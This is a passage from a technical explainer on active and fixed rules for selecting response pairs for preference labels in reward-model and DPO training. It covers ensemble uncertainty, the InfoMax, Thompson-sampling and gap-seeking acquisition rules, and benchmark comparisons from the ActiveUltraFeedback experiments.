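The first term is the total uncertainty about the verdict. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which member was right. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the uncertainty that comes from disagreement among the members, which is the only part that more labels can reduce.

The 0.53 bits for the middle pair is the drop in uncertainty about which half of the ensemble is right. Before the label, the two halves are equally likely to be right, so the uncertainty is one bit. If A wins, the half that predicted 0.9 becomes 90% likely to be right, and if B wins, the other half does. Either way, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. For the first pair, all members make the same prediction, so the label can't change how likely each one is to be right. The same is true when every member predicts 0.99.

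A rule based only on the entropy of the verdict would rate the first two pairs equally. Houlsby and colleagues cite demonstrations that such rules kept selecting the noisiest cases, where more data didn't help. Their formula avoids this by subtracting the noise.

How much of the uncertainty counts as noise depends partly on the statistical model. *RewardUQ* (2026) follows the more common convention, in which each response has a definite true reward and all the noise comes from randomly drawing a preference label based on the gap between two rewards. Any spread in a reward model's estimates is then epistemic by definition. The alternative is to treat the rewards themselves as noisy, in which case more labels can reduce only part of that spread.

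The formula also depends on the ensemble's members disagreeing when their predictions are unreliable. If every member gives the losing response a 99% chance of winning, the calculated information is zero, although the label would be one of the most useful in the dataset. Members that share an architecture and training data can easily make the same mistake.

### Why a fixed rule keeps buying settled labels

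A fixed rule can't check for any of this because it ignores earlier labels. Suppose a project pairs answers from a large model with answers from a very small one and pays a judge to label every pair. The first labels may be informative. After a few hundred, a reward model trained on them might predict that the large model's answer wins 99% of the time, with the whole ensemble in agreement. Further labels would then add almost nothing, but the rule would still send thousands more pairs to the judge.

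Random pairing also spends annotation budget on pairs for which no label can settle which answer is better. If the pool contains two answers with the same content in slightly different words, random pairing will sometimes select them.

Developers can improve a fixed rule in advance, for example by filtering out near-identical answers or pairs with an obvious winner. This removes labels that were predictable at the start, but not those that become predictable later. Asghari and colleagues note that a pair becomes more or less informative as labels come in.

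Labels lose value quickly in the ensemble that split between 0.9 and 0.1. The first label was worth 0.53 bits, and it moved the odds between the two halves to 90 to 10. If the next pair is a near-copy on which both halves make the same predictions as before, its label is worth 0.21 bits. If that label agrees with the first, a third is worth 0.03 bits. Under a fixed rule, all three labels cost the same.

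Adaptive selection can make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Retraining a reward model after every label takes too long, so most methods choose a batch of pairs at once. *BatchBALD* (2019) describes the usual shortcut, which is to score each candidate separately and take the highest-scoring ones. The paper writes the value of such a batch as the sum of the individual scores. For three near-copies of the split pair, that sum is 1.59 bits, but the three labels together are worth only 0.86 bits. They could never be worth more than 1 bit, because the only open question is which half of the ensemble is right.

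Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, measured the problem on human comparisons of summaries. Their pool held about 93,000 pairs but only about 14,000 different Reddit posts, so it contained many near-repeats. When they chose batches by mutual information alone, only about 70% of the posts in a batch were distinct, and the preference model was no better than one trained on randomly chosen pairs. When they added a term that favors posts unlike those already labeled, the method needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict preferences equally well on Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on news articles, which were not in its training data.

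These figures measure how well a model predicts human verdicts. Melo and colleagues did not go on to train a language model. Still, the figures suggest that a good measure of the information in one label isn't enough by itself, even when the measure uses every label collected so far.

### Random and adaptive pairing on a tight budget

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, tested adaptive pairing in a simulation with no language model. They gave each of 100 items a hidden value drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200. A simulated judge compared items two at a time, usually preferring the one with the higher value and sometimes declaring a tie. They scored each method by the correlation between its estimated values and the hidden ones.

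The standard method compared random pairs and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results. The main alternatives borrowed from Swiss chess tournaments, in which each round matches players with similar scores. They gave each item an Elo rating, the running score used in chess, and updated the ratings after each round before choosing the next pairs. A variant called Swiss InfoGain instead ranked possible pairs by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one item beats the other, calculated from their current ratings.

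In the first experiment, most methods used about 550 comparisons, or 11 appearances per item. Two exhaustive methods compared all 4,950 possible pairs and reached a correlation of about 0.96. Swiss InfoGain reached a higher correlation than both with a ninth as many comparisons. Both methods that used Swiss rounds throughout beat Bradley-Terry with random pairs, but a hybrid that spent half its budget on random pairs before switching to Swiss rounds did worse than Bradley-Terry.

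Some of these comparisons change both how pairs are chosen and how values are estimated, because the Swiss methods use Elo ratings instead of a Bradley-Terry fit. The pseudocode also fits the Bradley-Terry model with only 20 small steps, which may have worsened its results. The cleanest comparison is between two methods that both use Elo ratings, one with random pairs and one with a Swiss tournament. The random version did worse than Bradley-Terry and the Swiss version did better, so the difference between them must come from the pairing.

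In the second experiment, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos varied the budget from 500 to 20,000 comparisons and averaged the results over 100 random seeds. Swiss InfoGain led over most of that range. The better of the exhaustive methods overtook it only above 15,000 comparisons, and random pairs with Bradley-Terry only above 17,500. Exhaustive comparison worked best when the budget was large enough.

The size of the saving is less certain. Swiss InfoGain reportedly needed about 550 comparisons in the first experiment and fewer than 2,500 on average in the second. The reported 86% gain in efficiency over random pairing matches a drop from 17,500 comparisons to 2,500. The paper is also inconsistent about how noisy the judge was. An item with a 400-point lead wins about 90% of the time according to the text, but 73% of the time under the formula as printed.

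The paper also uses "information gain" to mean p(1 − p), which measures how uncertain the verdict is and is not mutual information. With a single rating per item, the method can't distinguish an unfamiliar pair from a true tie. This probably matters less in a simulation where every item starts out unknown than in a preference dataset, where a pool may contain several equally good answers. The simulation also allowed comparisons between any two items, whereas a real project usually compares only responses to the same prompt and may have just six possible pairs per prompt.

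### A useful pair with a worthless label

The discussion so far concerns what a label adds to an estimate of quality. When the pair is then used in DPO training, its weight depends on the margin, in implicit reward, by which the model being trained already favors the chosen response, and not on the judge's certainty. The weight falls from 0.5 at a margin of zero to 0.047 at a margin of 3. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weight.

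A pair with an obvious winner, such as a clear explanation of why bread rises paired with a garbled one, starts training with the same weight as any other pair. It can train the model well even though its label wasn't worth paying for.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, treat the two kinds of value as one. They select pairs with a small implicit reward margin because, they argue, both the entropy and the training weight are highest when the margin is zero. That is true only if no margin is negative. When a model orders a pair wrongly, the margin is negative, and as it falls further, the weight keeps rising toward 1 while the entropy falls. Their method ranks pairs by signed margin, so it first takes the pairs that the selecting model orders most wrongly.

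Training on the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins beat training on the full dataset in more than 67.5% of tests. The tests covered four datasets and included both reward models and DPO. But every pair already had a label, which is needed to calculate the signed margin, so the method saves training time but doesn't reduce annotation.

A pair's DPO weight doesn't determine its training value by itself, either. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate how much each pair would improve a model's predictions on other preferences. They multiply the pair's DPO weight by how closely its gradient matches the direction that would help on a separate validation set. They divided 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by this score and continued training two small models on each third. The middle third steadily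 improved the models on 300 test pairs. The lowest third made them worse, and the highest third helped at first but then caused overfitting.

Zhang and colleagues also found that pairs with larger margins tended to have higher scores, with a correlation of 0.67 on one model. This is hard to reconcile with choosing the pairs with the smallest margins. One possible reason is that Qi and colleagues calculated margins with a separate model already trained on preferences, while Zhang and colleagues used the model they were training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a pair can help one model and harm another, so no single ranking of pairs would suit every project.

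Pairs that a judge scores close together can also make poor training data. Xiao and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned Llama model on pairs in which the chosen response scored two standard deviations above the average and the rejected response scored one above it. The model won 34.6% of comparisons, compared with 45.2% when it was trained on the best and worst of just five answers.

We can therefore ask two separate questions about a pair.

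| | Reward models disagree about the winner | Reward models agree on a clear winner |
|---|---|---|
| **The language model barely separates the two responses** | Buy the label and train on the pair | Train on the pair with the predicted label |
| **The language model already separates them widely** | Buy the label, since the model may have the order wrong | Skip the pair if the model has the same winner |

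Active-learning theory treats obvious comparisons as nearly worthless, while the delta learning hypothesis holds that pairs from a larger and a smaller model can train a student well without any judging. Both can be right about the same pair, because a pair can be useful for training even when paying for its label would add almost no information.

The results from Geng and colleagues also show the reverse case, in which informative labels didn't improve training. GPT-4o's labels differed from the size rule on about a fifth of their pairs. Each label would have carried about 0.71 bits for someone who knew only which model wrote which answer, far more than a label on an obvious comparison. But the student trained on GPT-4o's labels did no better than the one trained on the size rule.

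*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) bases a training method on this distinction. The language model being trained writes 20 answers to each prompt, and each member of a reward ensemble votes for the best one. If the votes are widely split, the method pays for a label on a pair about which the ensemble is uncertain. If the votes mostly agree, it selects the pair with the most predictable winner and uses the ensemble's prediction as the label. Both kinds of pair train the language model, but only the paid labels train the ensemble, because otherwise it would learn from its own predictions.

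Singhal and colleagues tested AERO on two models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. For the same number of paid labels, it had higher win rates than three other methods through most or all of training, though its lead over the strongest of them was small on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The reward model that supplied the paid labels also determined the win rates, which may have inflated them for all the methods. AERO also adds free pairs to the paid ones, so it trains on more pairs per paid label than a method that pays for every label. It is therefore unclear from the win rates how much of the gain came from choosing better labels to buy and how much from training on the free pairs.

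## How uncertainty-driven selection chooses a pair

An adaptive rule needs an estimate of how good each response to a prompt is, and a measure of how far off that estimate could be, before the judge evaluates any of them. In ActiveUltraFeedback, the pipeline of Melikidze and colleagues, a helper reward model provides both and keeps training as labels arrive.

### One pass through the loop

The dataset starts empty. The pipeline takes the 60,829 UltraFeedback prompts in 951 batches of up to 64 and repeats five steps for each batch:

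1. Thirty language models answer every prompt, which gives 1,920 responses. Each model also receives a randomly drawn instruction to be helpful, truthful or honest, to add variety.
2. The helper predicts a reward for every response and puts an interval around it.
3. The acquisition rule picks two responses per prompt, out of 435 possible pairs.
4. The judge scores those two, and the one with the higher score becomes the chosen response.
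5. The 64 new pairs join the dataset, and the helper trains on the labels collected so far.

The judge therefore scores 128 responses per batch, while pairing the best response with the worst would require scoring all 1,920. Each prompt appears only once, so a poor choice in the third batch stays in the dataset permanently. Its label can still improve later choices, but only from the fourth batch onward, because the helper doesn't change within a batch.

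### Twenty small heads on a frozen model

The helper consists of a large language model that stays fixed, called the backbone, and 20 small networks, called heads, that are retrained after every batch. The backbone is Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model already trained to score responses. It converts a prompt and a response into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text. Each head takes this embedding and outputs a reward. A head has two layers of 128 units, so retraining all 20 takes little compute.

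The heads form an ensemble that learns from the same labels but starts from different random weights, so their disagreement about a response indicates how uncertain its reward is. The helper's estimate r is the average of the 20 rewards, and its uncertainty s is their standard deviation. The interval runs from r − βs to r + βs, where β is 1 or 2 depending on the acquisition rule. If the heads' rewards were normally distributed, the interval would cover about 68% of them when β is 1 and 95% when β is 2. The interval measures only how much the heads disagree, so the true reward can lie outside it.

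Training minimises the following loss for each head, averaged over the pairs:

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + γ(r_chosen + r_rejected)² + ζ‖φ − φ₀‖²

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The other two are regularisers, penalties that keep the spread of the heads meaningful.

The γ term keeps the heads' rewards from differing by arbitrary constants. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, so a head can add any constant to all its rewards without changing the loss. Suppose one head gives two responses rewards of 2 and 1, and another gives them 12 and 11. Both heads predict that the first response wins 73% of the time, but the standard deviation of its two rewards, 2 and 12, is 7.1, which would make it look extremely uncertain. The penalty removes these offsets by pulling each pair's rewards toward a sum of zero.

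The ζ term stops the heads from becoming copies of one another. It adds a penalty that grows as a head's current weights φ move away from their random starting values φ₀. Training on labels can still make the heads agree on familiar kinds of response, but they keep some of their original disagreement on unfamiliar ones.

Melikidze and colleagues set γ to 0.01 and start ζ at 1, then multiply ζ by a constant factor below 1 after each batch. The best factor depended on the acquisition rule. With a factor of 0.999, ζ is still about 0.39 at the end of the UltraFeedback prompts. With 0.99, it halves every 69 batches and is close to zero by the end.

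Asghari and colleagues use another method to keep the predictions of their 100 ensemble heads different. Each head adds the output of a trainable network to that of a fixed random network. Training can cancel out the random part on responses like those already labeled, but on other responses the random parts still keep the heads' predictions different.

### How far to trust the intervals

Every adaptive rule depends on these intervals, so their reliability matters. *RewardUQ*, which shares several authors with ActiveUltraFeedback and supplied the code for its helper, compares four ways of producing them. The first is the ensemble of 20 heads. The second trains eight sets of add-on weights that modify the whole language model. The third randomly switches off parts of a DPO-trained model's final layer 20 times to see how much the model's implicit rewards change. The fourth uses a single linear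 head and calculates the uncertainty in its weights with a formula.

The researchers trained each kind of model on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs each, and tested it on the RewardBench benchmark. They count a prediction as confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. Their main score rises with confident correct predictions and falls with confident wrong ones.

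The linear head led in most settings but did worse than the 20 heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model had a larger effect than the choice of method. Methods that keep the backbone frozen did much better with a Skywork reward model than with an ordinary Qwen 3 model, probably because small heads can use only what is already in the embedding. ActiveUltraFeedback's choice of backbone fits this result.

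The researchers also checked calibration, meaning whether a response with a predicted 80% chance of winning wins about 80% of the time. The average error in the predicted chances was usually below 10 percentage points, and the average error in their upper and lower bounds was usually below 4. One exception was the ensemble of heads on an ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, whose bounds became much less accurate. The researchers suggest overfitting as the cause.

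The low error for the bounds is weaker evidence than it seems, because the measure counts only bounds that are too tight. A model that put every chance of winning between 0% and 100% would have no error, but its intervals would be useless for choosing pairs. The main score does penalise overly wide intervals, and on that score larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

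*RewardUQ* also tests models after they have trained on a complete dataset. In the adaptive loop, the helper has very few labels at first, and later it learns only from pairs its own acquisition rule selected. The paper doesn't test whether better intervals lead to better pairs.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence from inside a loop. The researchers trained an ensemble of 10 heads on Google's Gemini Nano, using a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro as a simulated judge. For one test prompt, this judge preferred the first of two answers 57.5% of the time. The ensemble's estimate sometimes fell below 50% but later recovered, and the upper end of its interval never fell below 50%. A method that chose its comparisons with a single reward model and no intervals still predicted that the judge would prefer the second answer after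 40,000 comparisons. The researchers chose this prompt as an illustration, so it shows how intervals can help but not how often they do.

### Four responses to one prompt

A small example shows how the acquisition rules use the intervals. Suppose the helper has produced these for four responses to one prompt (invented numbers):

| Response | Lower bound | Average reward | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
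| A | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| C | −0.7 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| D | −1.9 | −1.5 | −1.1 |

A and B both look good, D looks bad, and the heads disagree about C. Several of the rules turn these intervals into a range for the chance that one response beats another:

highest chance that A beats B = σ(upper bound of A − lower bound of B)

lowest chance that A beats B = σ(lower bound of A − upper bound of B)

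For A and B, the highest chance is σ(2.2 − 1.5) = σ(0.7) = 0.668, and the lowest is σ(1.8 − 2.1) = σ(−0.3) = 0.426. The six possible pairs give these ranges:

| Pair | Lowest chance that the first wins | Highest chance | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.426 | 0.668 | 0.243 |
| A and C | 0.525 | 0.948 | 0.423 |
| A and D | 0.948 | 0.984 | 0.036 |
| B and C | 0.450 | 0.943 | 0.493 |
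| B and D | 0.931 | 0.982 | 0.051 |
| C and D | 0.599 | 0.973 | 0.375 |

The six acquisition rules below choose three different pairs from this table because some are designed to reduce uncertainty, some to find the best response, and some to find a wide quality gap.

### Rules that reduce uncertainty

InfoMax picks the pair with the widest range:

maximise (highest chance that i beats j) − (lowest chance that i beats j)

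In this example, the rule selects B and C, with a width of 0.493. The quality of the responses affects the choice only through the logistic function, which flattens when one response is far ahead. C and D have the widest combined intervals, at 3.2 reward points against 3.0 for B and C. But C is probably well ahead of D, so the uncertainty about C's reward has less effect on its chance of winning.

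Melikidze and colleagues credit InfoMax to Saha, in *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits* (2021). The name causes some confusion, because Dwaracherla and colleagues use "infomax" for a different rule, which Asghari and colleagues also use. That rule has each ensemble member predict the chance that one response beats the other, and picks the pair whose predictions vary the most:

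maximise the variance, over members k, of σ(rₖ(i) − rₖ(j))

where rₖ(i) is the reward that member k gives to response i. The intervals alone aren't enough to calculate this variance, because it also depends on whether the members' errors go together. If their errors on different responses were independent, the variance rule would pick B and C too.

The two rules differ most on near-copies. Suppose we add a fifth response, E, which rewords C slightly and has the same interval, from −0.7 to 1.7. InfoMax calculates the range for C and E as σ(2.4) − σ(−2.4) = 0.917 − 0.083 = 0.83, wider than for any other pair, and sends them to the judge. But each head gives C and E nearly the same reward, so it predicts that each has about a 50% chance of winning. The variance across heads is therefore close to zero, and the variance rule avoids the pair. InfoMax wrongly selects it because the range combines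 the best case for one response with the worst case for the other, even if no single head predicts both.

Choosing informative pairs can still be a poor use of labels. Dwaracherla and colleagues point out that their version of infomax may refine the estimate for a response that earlier labels have already shown to be bad. In their experiments, it did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling.

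### Rules that look for the best response

Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB come from research on dueling bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses two options and finds out only which one wins. The usual goal is to choose options nearly as good as the best one, even while still learning which one that is. This goal makes sense for a recommender system, because a person has to put up with its bad suggestions.

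Double Thompson sampling, which dates from 2016, chooses each response with a probability that depends on how likely it is to be the best. The version by Melikidze and colleagues draws a number uniformly at random from each response's interval and picks the response with the highest number. It then repeats the draws until a different response has the highest number, and that response completes the pair.

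C can never come first in the example, because its upper bound of 1.7 is below A's lower bound of 1.8. D can't either, so the first pick is always A or B. B can come first only if both numbers land between 1.8 and 2.1, where the two intervals overlap. A's number lands there with probability 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, and B's with probability 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. If both do, each is equally likely to be higher. B therefore comes first about 19% of the time (0.75 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1875), and A the other 81%. The redraws then continue until the other one comes first, so the pair is A and B either way.

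The rule stops redrawing after a set number of tries and picks the second response at random. With the limit of 30 tries that Dwaracherla and colleagues used, this would happen about once in 600 prompts like this one.

Dwaracherla and colleagues implement the rule differently. They pick one head at random and take the response it scores highest, then repeat with another head until the responses differ. Each choice compares rewards from a single head, and those rewards can fall outside the intervals. In our example with β at 1, drawing from the intervals gives C no chance of being the best, while a normal distribution with the same average and spread would give it about a 10% chance.

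MaxMinLCB has the same goal but involves no random draws, except to break ties. Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause introduced it in *Bandits with Preference Feedback* (2024). LCB stands for lower confidence bound, the lowest plausible chance of winning. The rule works in two steps:

first response = the i whose lowest chance against its toughest rival is highest

second response = the j against which i has the lowest chance

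A's toughest rival is B, against which A's lowest chance is 0.426. For the other three responses, the toughest rival is A. B's lowest chance against A is σ(1.5 − 2.2) = 0.332, C's is σ(−0.7 − 2.2) = 0.052, and D's is σ(−1.9 − 2.2) = 0.016. A has the highest of these four values, so it is the first response. The second is always the remaining response with the highest upper bound, since it has the highest plausible chance of beating the first. Here that is B.

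Both rules would help us decide whether A or B is better. That was useful to Dwaracherla and colleagues, who used the finished reward model to choose the best of 100 answers. Double Thompson sampling was the best rule they tested. But a preference dataset also needs rejected responses, and the ones these rules produce are almost as good as the chosen responses. Unlike a recommender system, a developer building a dataset loses nothing by showing the judge a terrible answer.

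### Rules that look for a wide gap

Melikidze and colleagues used the delta learning hypothesis of Geng and colleagues to design two rules that pair a good response with a bad one.

Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a number from each response's interval and picks the response with the highest number, as double Thompson sampling does. It then draws again and picks the response with the lowest number. In the example, the first pick is still A about 81% of the time and B about 19%. The second is always D, because its upper bound of −1.1 is below C's lower bound of −0.7.

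DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest plausible chance that one response beats the other. UCB stands for upper confidence bound:

maximise σ(upper bound of i − lower bound of j)

For A and D this is σ(2.2 + 1.9) = σ(4.1) = 0.984, just above B and D at σ(4.0) = 0.982. DeltaUCB therefore picks A and D every time. Since the logistic function always rises with the difference, the rule simply takes the response with the highest upper bound and the one with the lowest lower bound. (If a single response has both, the rule compares the remaining combinations.)

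InfoMax ranks the pair A and D last of the six because the winner is almost certain, while DeltaUCB ranks it first. The gap rules use the helper mainly to find a good and a bad response without collecting 30 scores, and use the label as a check.

They still explore to some extent, because a response with an uncertain reward has a wide interval, which is more likely to reach either extreme. How much they explore depends on β. If we double β, the interval for C widens to between −1.9 and 2.9, giving C the highest upper bound of the four. DeltaUCB then picks C and D, while MaxMinLCB picks A and C. InfoMax still picks B and C.

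With the original intervals, the rules make these choices:

| Aim | Rule | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce uncertainty | InfoMax | B and C |
| Reduce uncertainty | Variance of the predicted chance | B and C, if errors are independent |
| Find the best response | Double Thompson sampling | A and B |
| Find the best response | MaxMinLCB | A and B |
| Find a wide gap | DRTS | A and D (81%) or B and D (19%) |
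| Find a wide gap | DeltaUCB | A and D |

### What the rules picked from real responses

The same three aims are visible in the datasets that Melikidze and colleagues built from the UltraFeedback prompts. They report the average judge score of the chosen and rejected responses under each rule, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Rule | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.51 |
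| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.27 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 0.18 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 2.78 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 2.59 |
| Random pair (fixed rule) | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.96 |
| Best against worst of 30 (fixed rule) | 4.93 | 1.61 | 3.32 |

Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found excellent responses but paired them with others that were nearly as good, so their average quality gaps were less than a third of the gap from random pairing. DRTS reached 84% of the gap from pairing the best response with the worst, and needed two scores per prompt instead of 30.

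InfoMax selected pairs in which both the chosen and the rejected responses were worse than those from random pairing. It favored responses from small, older models. Melikidze and colleagues explain that the large recent models almost always score close to 5, so the heads give their answers narrow intervals. The small models sometimes write a good answer but often fail, so their answers have wider intervals.

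All five adaptive rules used the same prompts, candidate pool, judge and kind of helper, and learned from each batch of labels. But their average gaps range from 0.18 to 2.78, mostly because they are designed to select different kinds of pair. This also affected the trained models. Those trained on pairs from the two gap rules beat those trained on random pairs, while those from the other three rules mostly did not.

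### Where the loop can break

When the loop starts, the helper has no information about which responses are better. Melikidze and colleagues note that it begins with random weights, although this applies only to the heads, not the backbone. In the first batch, DRTS and DeltaUCB therefore pair responses that the random heads happen to score high and low.

Rules that reduce uncertainty suffer less from this cold start. Asghari and colleagues' ensemble ranked "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." as the least informative pair of answers before it had been trained on any labels. Randomly initialised heads give similar rewards to responses with similar embeddings, so they can detect near-copies before they can measure quality.

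A cold start wastes a larger share of the annotation budget in a small project than in a large one. The first batch contains about 0.1% of the UltraFeedback prompts, so even 10 wasted batches would hardly matter. The lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues made only 1,530 comparisons, or 24 batches, so 10 wasted batches would use up about 40% of the budget. Smaller batches would let the helper learn sooner, but it would have to retrain more often.

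Early training can also make the heads too confident. Each update in ActiveUltraFeedback takes 100 training steps with 64 pairs per step. After the first batch there are only 64 labeled pairs, so the heads train on the same pairs about 100 times. The penalty for moving away from the starting weights is strongest at this stage, which should limit the overconfidence.

An overconfident ensemble is hard to correct because its mistakes affect which labels it gets. Suppose C in the example is the best response, with a true reward of 2.5, but the heads all estimate its reward at between 0.4 and 0.6. InfoMax would now pick A and B, because C no longer looks uncertain. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB would also pick A and B, while DRTS and DeltaUCB would make the same choices as before. None of these five rules would send C to the judge, so the labels for this prompt could not reveal the mistake.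 Labels for similar responses to other prompts still might, since the heads apply what they learn to every prompt. Random pairing would include C half the time.

More heads wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. All 20 use the same frozen embedding, so if the backbone gives a correct and an incorrect answer nearly the same embedding, every head will give them nearly the same reward.

The loop also depends on a varied candidate pool. Melikidze and colleagues tested this by running DRTS with four sets of models and training a language model on each resulting dataset with DPO. The table shows each trained model's gain over the starting model in percentage points, first on all four benchmarks and then without AlpacaEval 2, where the gains were largest.

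| Models in the pool | Average gain on four benchmarks | Average gain without AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| 15 largest | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| 15 smallest | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | 9.0 | 7.0 |

The pool of the 15 largest models gave the worst results, although it should contain the best responses on average. When nearly every response is good, DRTS can't find a bad one to reject. The pool of 10 models did about as well as the full pool on three of the benchmarks and needed only a third as many responses. The test covers only DRTS, which depends on wide gaps between responses more than most rules do, so it doesn't show how much variety the other rules need.

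Using a variety of models doesn't guarantee that the two responses in a pair will differ. If several models give the same short answer to a factual question, the pool contains near-copies, and InfoMax may select two of them. Melikidze and colleagues list stronger diversity constraints as future work.

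## Fixed and adaptive rules compared on the same prompts

In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Melikidze and colleagues compared nine rules for choosing response pairs, four fixed and five adaptive. The judge scored all 30 responses to every prompt before the comparison began, and each rule then used only the scores of the responses it selected. Two rules that chose the same pair got the same label, so differences between the datasets come from selection alone.

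### The models and the tests

Each rule chose one response pair for each of the 60,829 UltraFeedback prompts. Melikidze and colleagues then trained two models on each resulting dataset, a chat model with DPO and a separate reward model. Both started from the version of Tülu 3 8B that Geng and colleagues used, which had no preference training. They trained both with LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and adjusts a small set of added ones.

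The chat models were tested on GSM8K, AlpacaEval 2, IFEval and TruthfulQA. IFEval checks whether answers follow instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. The starting model scored 75.8% on GSM8K, 71.3% on IFEval, 46.8% on TruthfulQA and 8.3% on AlpacaEval 2.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark used for the reward models, has 1,865 prompts in six subsets. In five subsets, the reward model has to score one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. The sixth, called Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model does well there by scoring every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another. The overall score is the unweighted average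 of the six subset scores. The starting model gets 29.0%, barely better than guessing.

Training the same model twice on the same data gives slightly different scores. Melikidze and colleagues measured this variation by training on the original UltraFeedback pairs with five random seeds. The standard deviation was 0.3 percentage points for the average chat score and 1.1 for the RewardBench 2 score. They count differences of at least 0.8 points on the chat average and 2 points on RewardBench 2 as significant.

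The table lists the rules from the narrowest average quality gap to the widest. Gains are in percentage points over the starting model.

| Rule | Scores per prompt | Quality gap | Chat gain, four benchmarks | Chat gain without AlpacaEval 2 | RewardBench 2 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMinLCB (adaptive) | 2 | 0.18 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 23.0 |
| Double Thompson sampling (adaptive) | 2 | 0.27 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 22.4 |
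| InfoMax (adaptive) | 2 | 0.51 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| UltraFeedback rule (fixed) | 4 | 0.94 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 28.7 |
| Random pair (fixed) | 2 | 0.96 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 27.8 |
| Large over small Qwen (fixed) | 0 | 1.63 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 10.0 |
| DeltaUCB (adaptive) | 2 | 2.59 | 12.0 | 6.7 | 33.9 |
| DRTS (adaptive) | 2 | 2.78 | 12.7 | 8.3 | 31.2 |
| Best against worst of 30 (fixed) | 30 | 3.32 | 11.1 | 5.2 | 31.8 |

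The original UltraFeedback pairs, with responses from 2023 models, gave gains of 3.7 on chat and 29.5 on RewardBench 2. Applying the UltraFeedback rule to a pool of much newer models gave almost the same result.

### A wide gap mattered more than adapting

The five rules with an average gap below 1 gained at most 4.6 points on chat, and the four with a gap above 1.6 gained at least 11.1. Both groups include fixed and adaptive rules. Among the rules with narrow gaps, all three adaptive ones did worse than both fixed ones. A project that switched from random pairing to any of those three would have used the same number of scores and ended up with a worse chat model.

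Better chosen responses don't explain the difference in chat gains between the groups. Chosen responses average 4.75 under both the UltraFeedback rule and DRTS. Rejected responses average 3.81 under the UltraFeedback rule, which had a chat gain of 3.6, and 1.97 under DRTS, which had a gain of 12.7. Random pairing and the large-over-small rule also have similar chosen averages, at 4.52 and 4.55. Their rejected responses average 3.56 and 2.92, and their chat gains were 4.6 and 13.7.

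Double Thompson sampling's chosen responses averaged 4.86, higher than those of any of these rules, but its rejected responses averaged 4.58. On such pairs, DPO trains the model to avoid answers that the judge rated nearly perfect. Geng and colleagues had already found that the same starting model got worse after training on two datasets of this kind.

The UltraFeedback rule scores two more responses per prompt than random pairing, but the gap between its chosen and rejected responses is slightly narrower. If quality followed a normal curve, the gap would be about a fifth wider than random pairing's. But most scores in this pool are close to 5, with a long tail of low ones, so taking the best of four raises the average chosen score by only 0.23 points. The average rejected score rises by 0.25 because the rule rejects a random one of the other three responses, while random pairing always rejects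 the worse of its two.

A wider gap isn't always better. Pairing the best response with the worst gave the widest gap and the best chosen responses, but the smallest chat gain of the four wide-gap rules. The model trained on these pairs also lost 1.6 points on IFEval. Xiao and colleagues likewise found that the worst response worked poorly as the rejected one, although their candidates all came from one model.

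DRTS and DeltaUCB matched or beat the best-against-worst rule here with 2 scores per prompt instead of 30, but it's unclear how much of that saving came from adapting. The helper's backbone was already a capable reward model before the loop began, and Malik and colleagues list it at 75.5% on RewardBench 2. A fixed rule could use that model, unchanged, to rank the 30 responses and send only the top and bottom ones to the judge, which would also take 2 scores per prompt. Melikidze and colleagues didn't include such a rule, so we can't tell how much of the helper's performance came from the new labels and how much from its earlier training.

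### AlpacaEval 2 and the average

AlpacaEval 2 has a large effect on the chat averages. Gains on it reached 31.6 points, while the largest gain on any other benchmark was 15.0. Melikidze and colleagues acknowledge this and also plot their results without AlpacaEval 2.

Leaving it out moves DRTS ahead of the large-over-small rule, though by less than the 0.8 points that count as significant. The best-against-worst rule drops to 5.2. DRTS's lead over random pairing shrinks from 8.1 points to 4.7, still well above that threshold.

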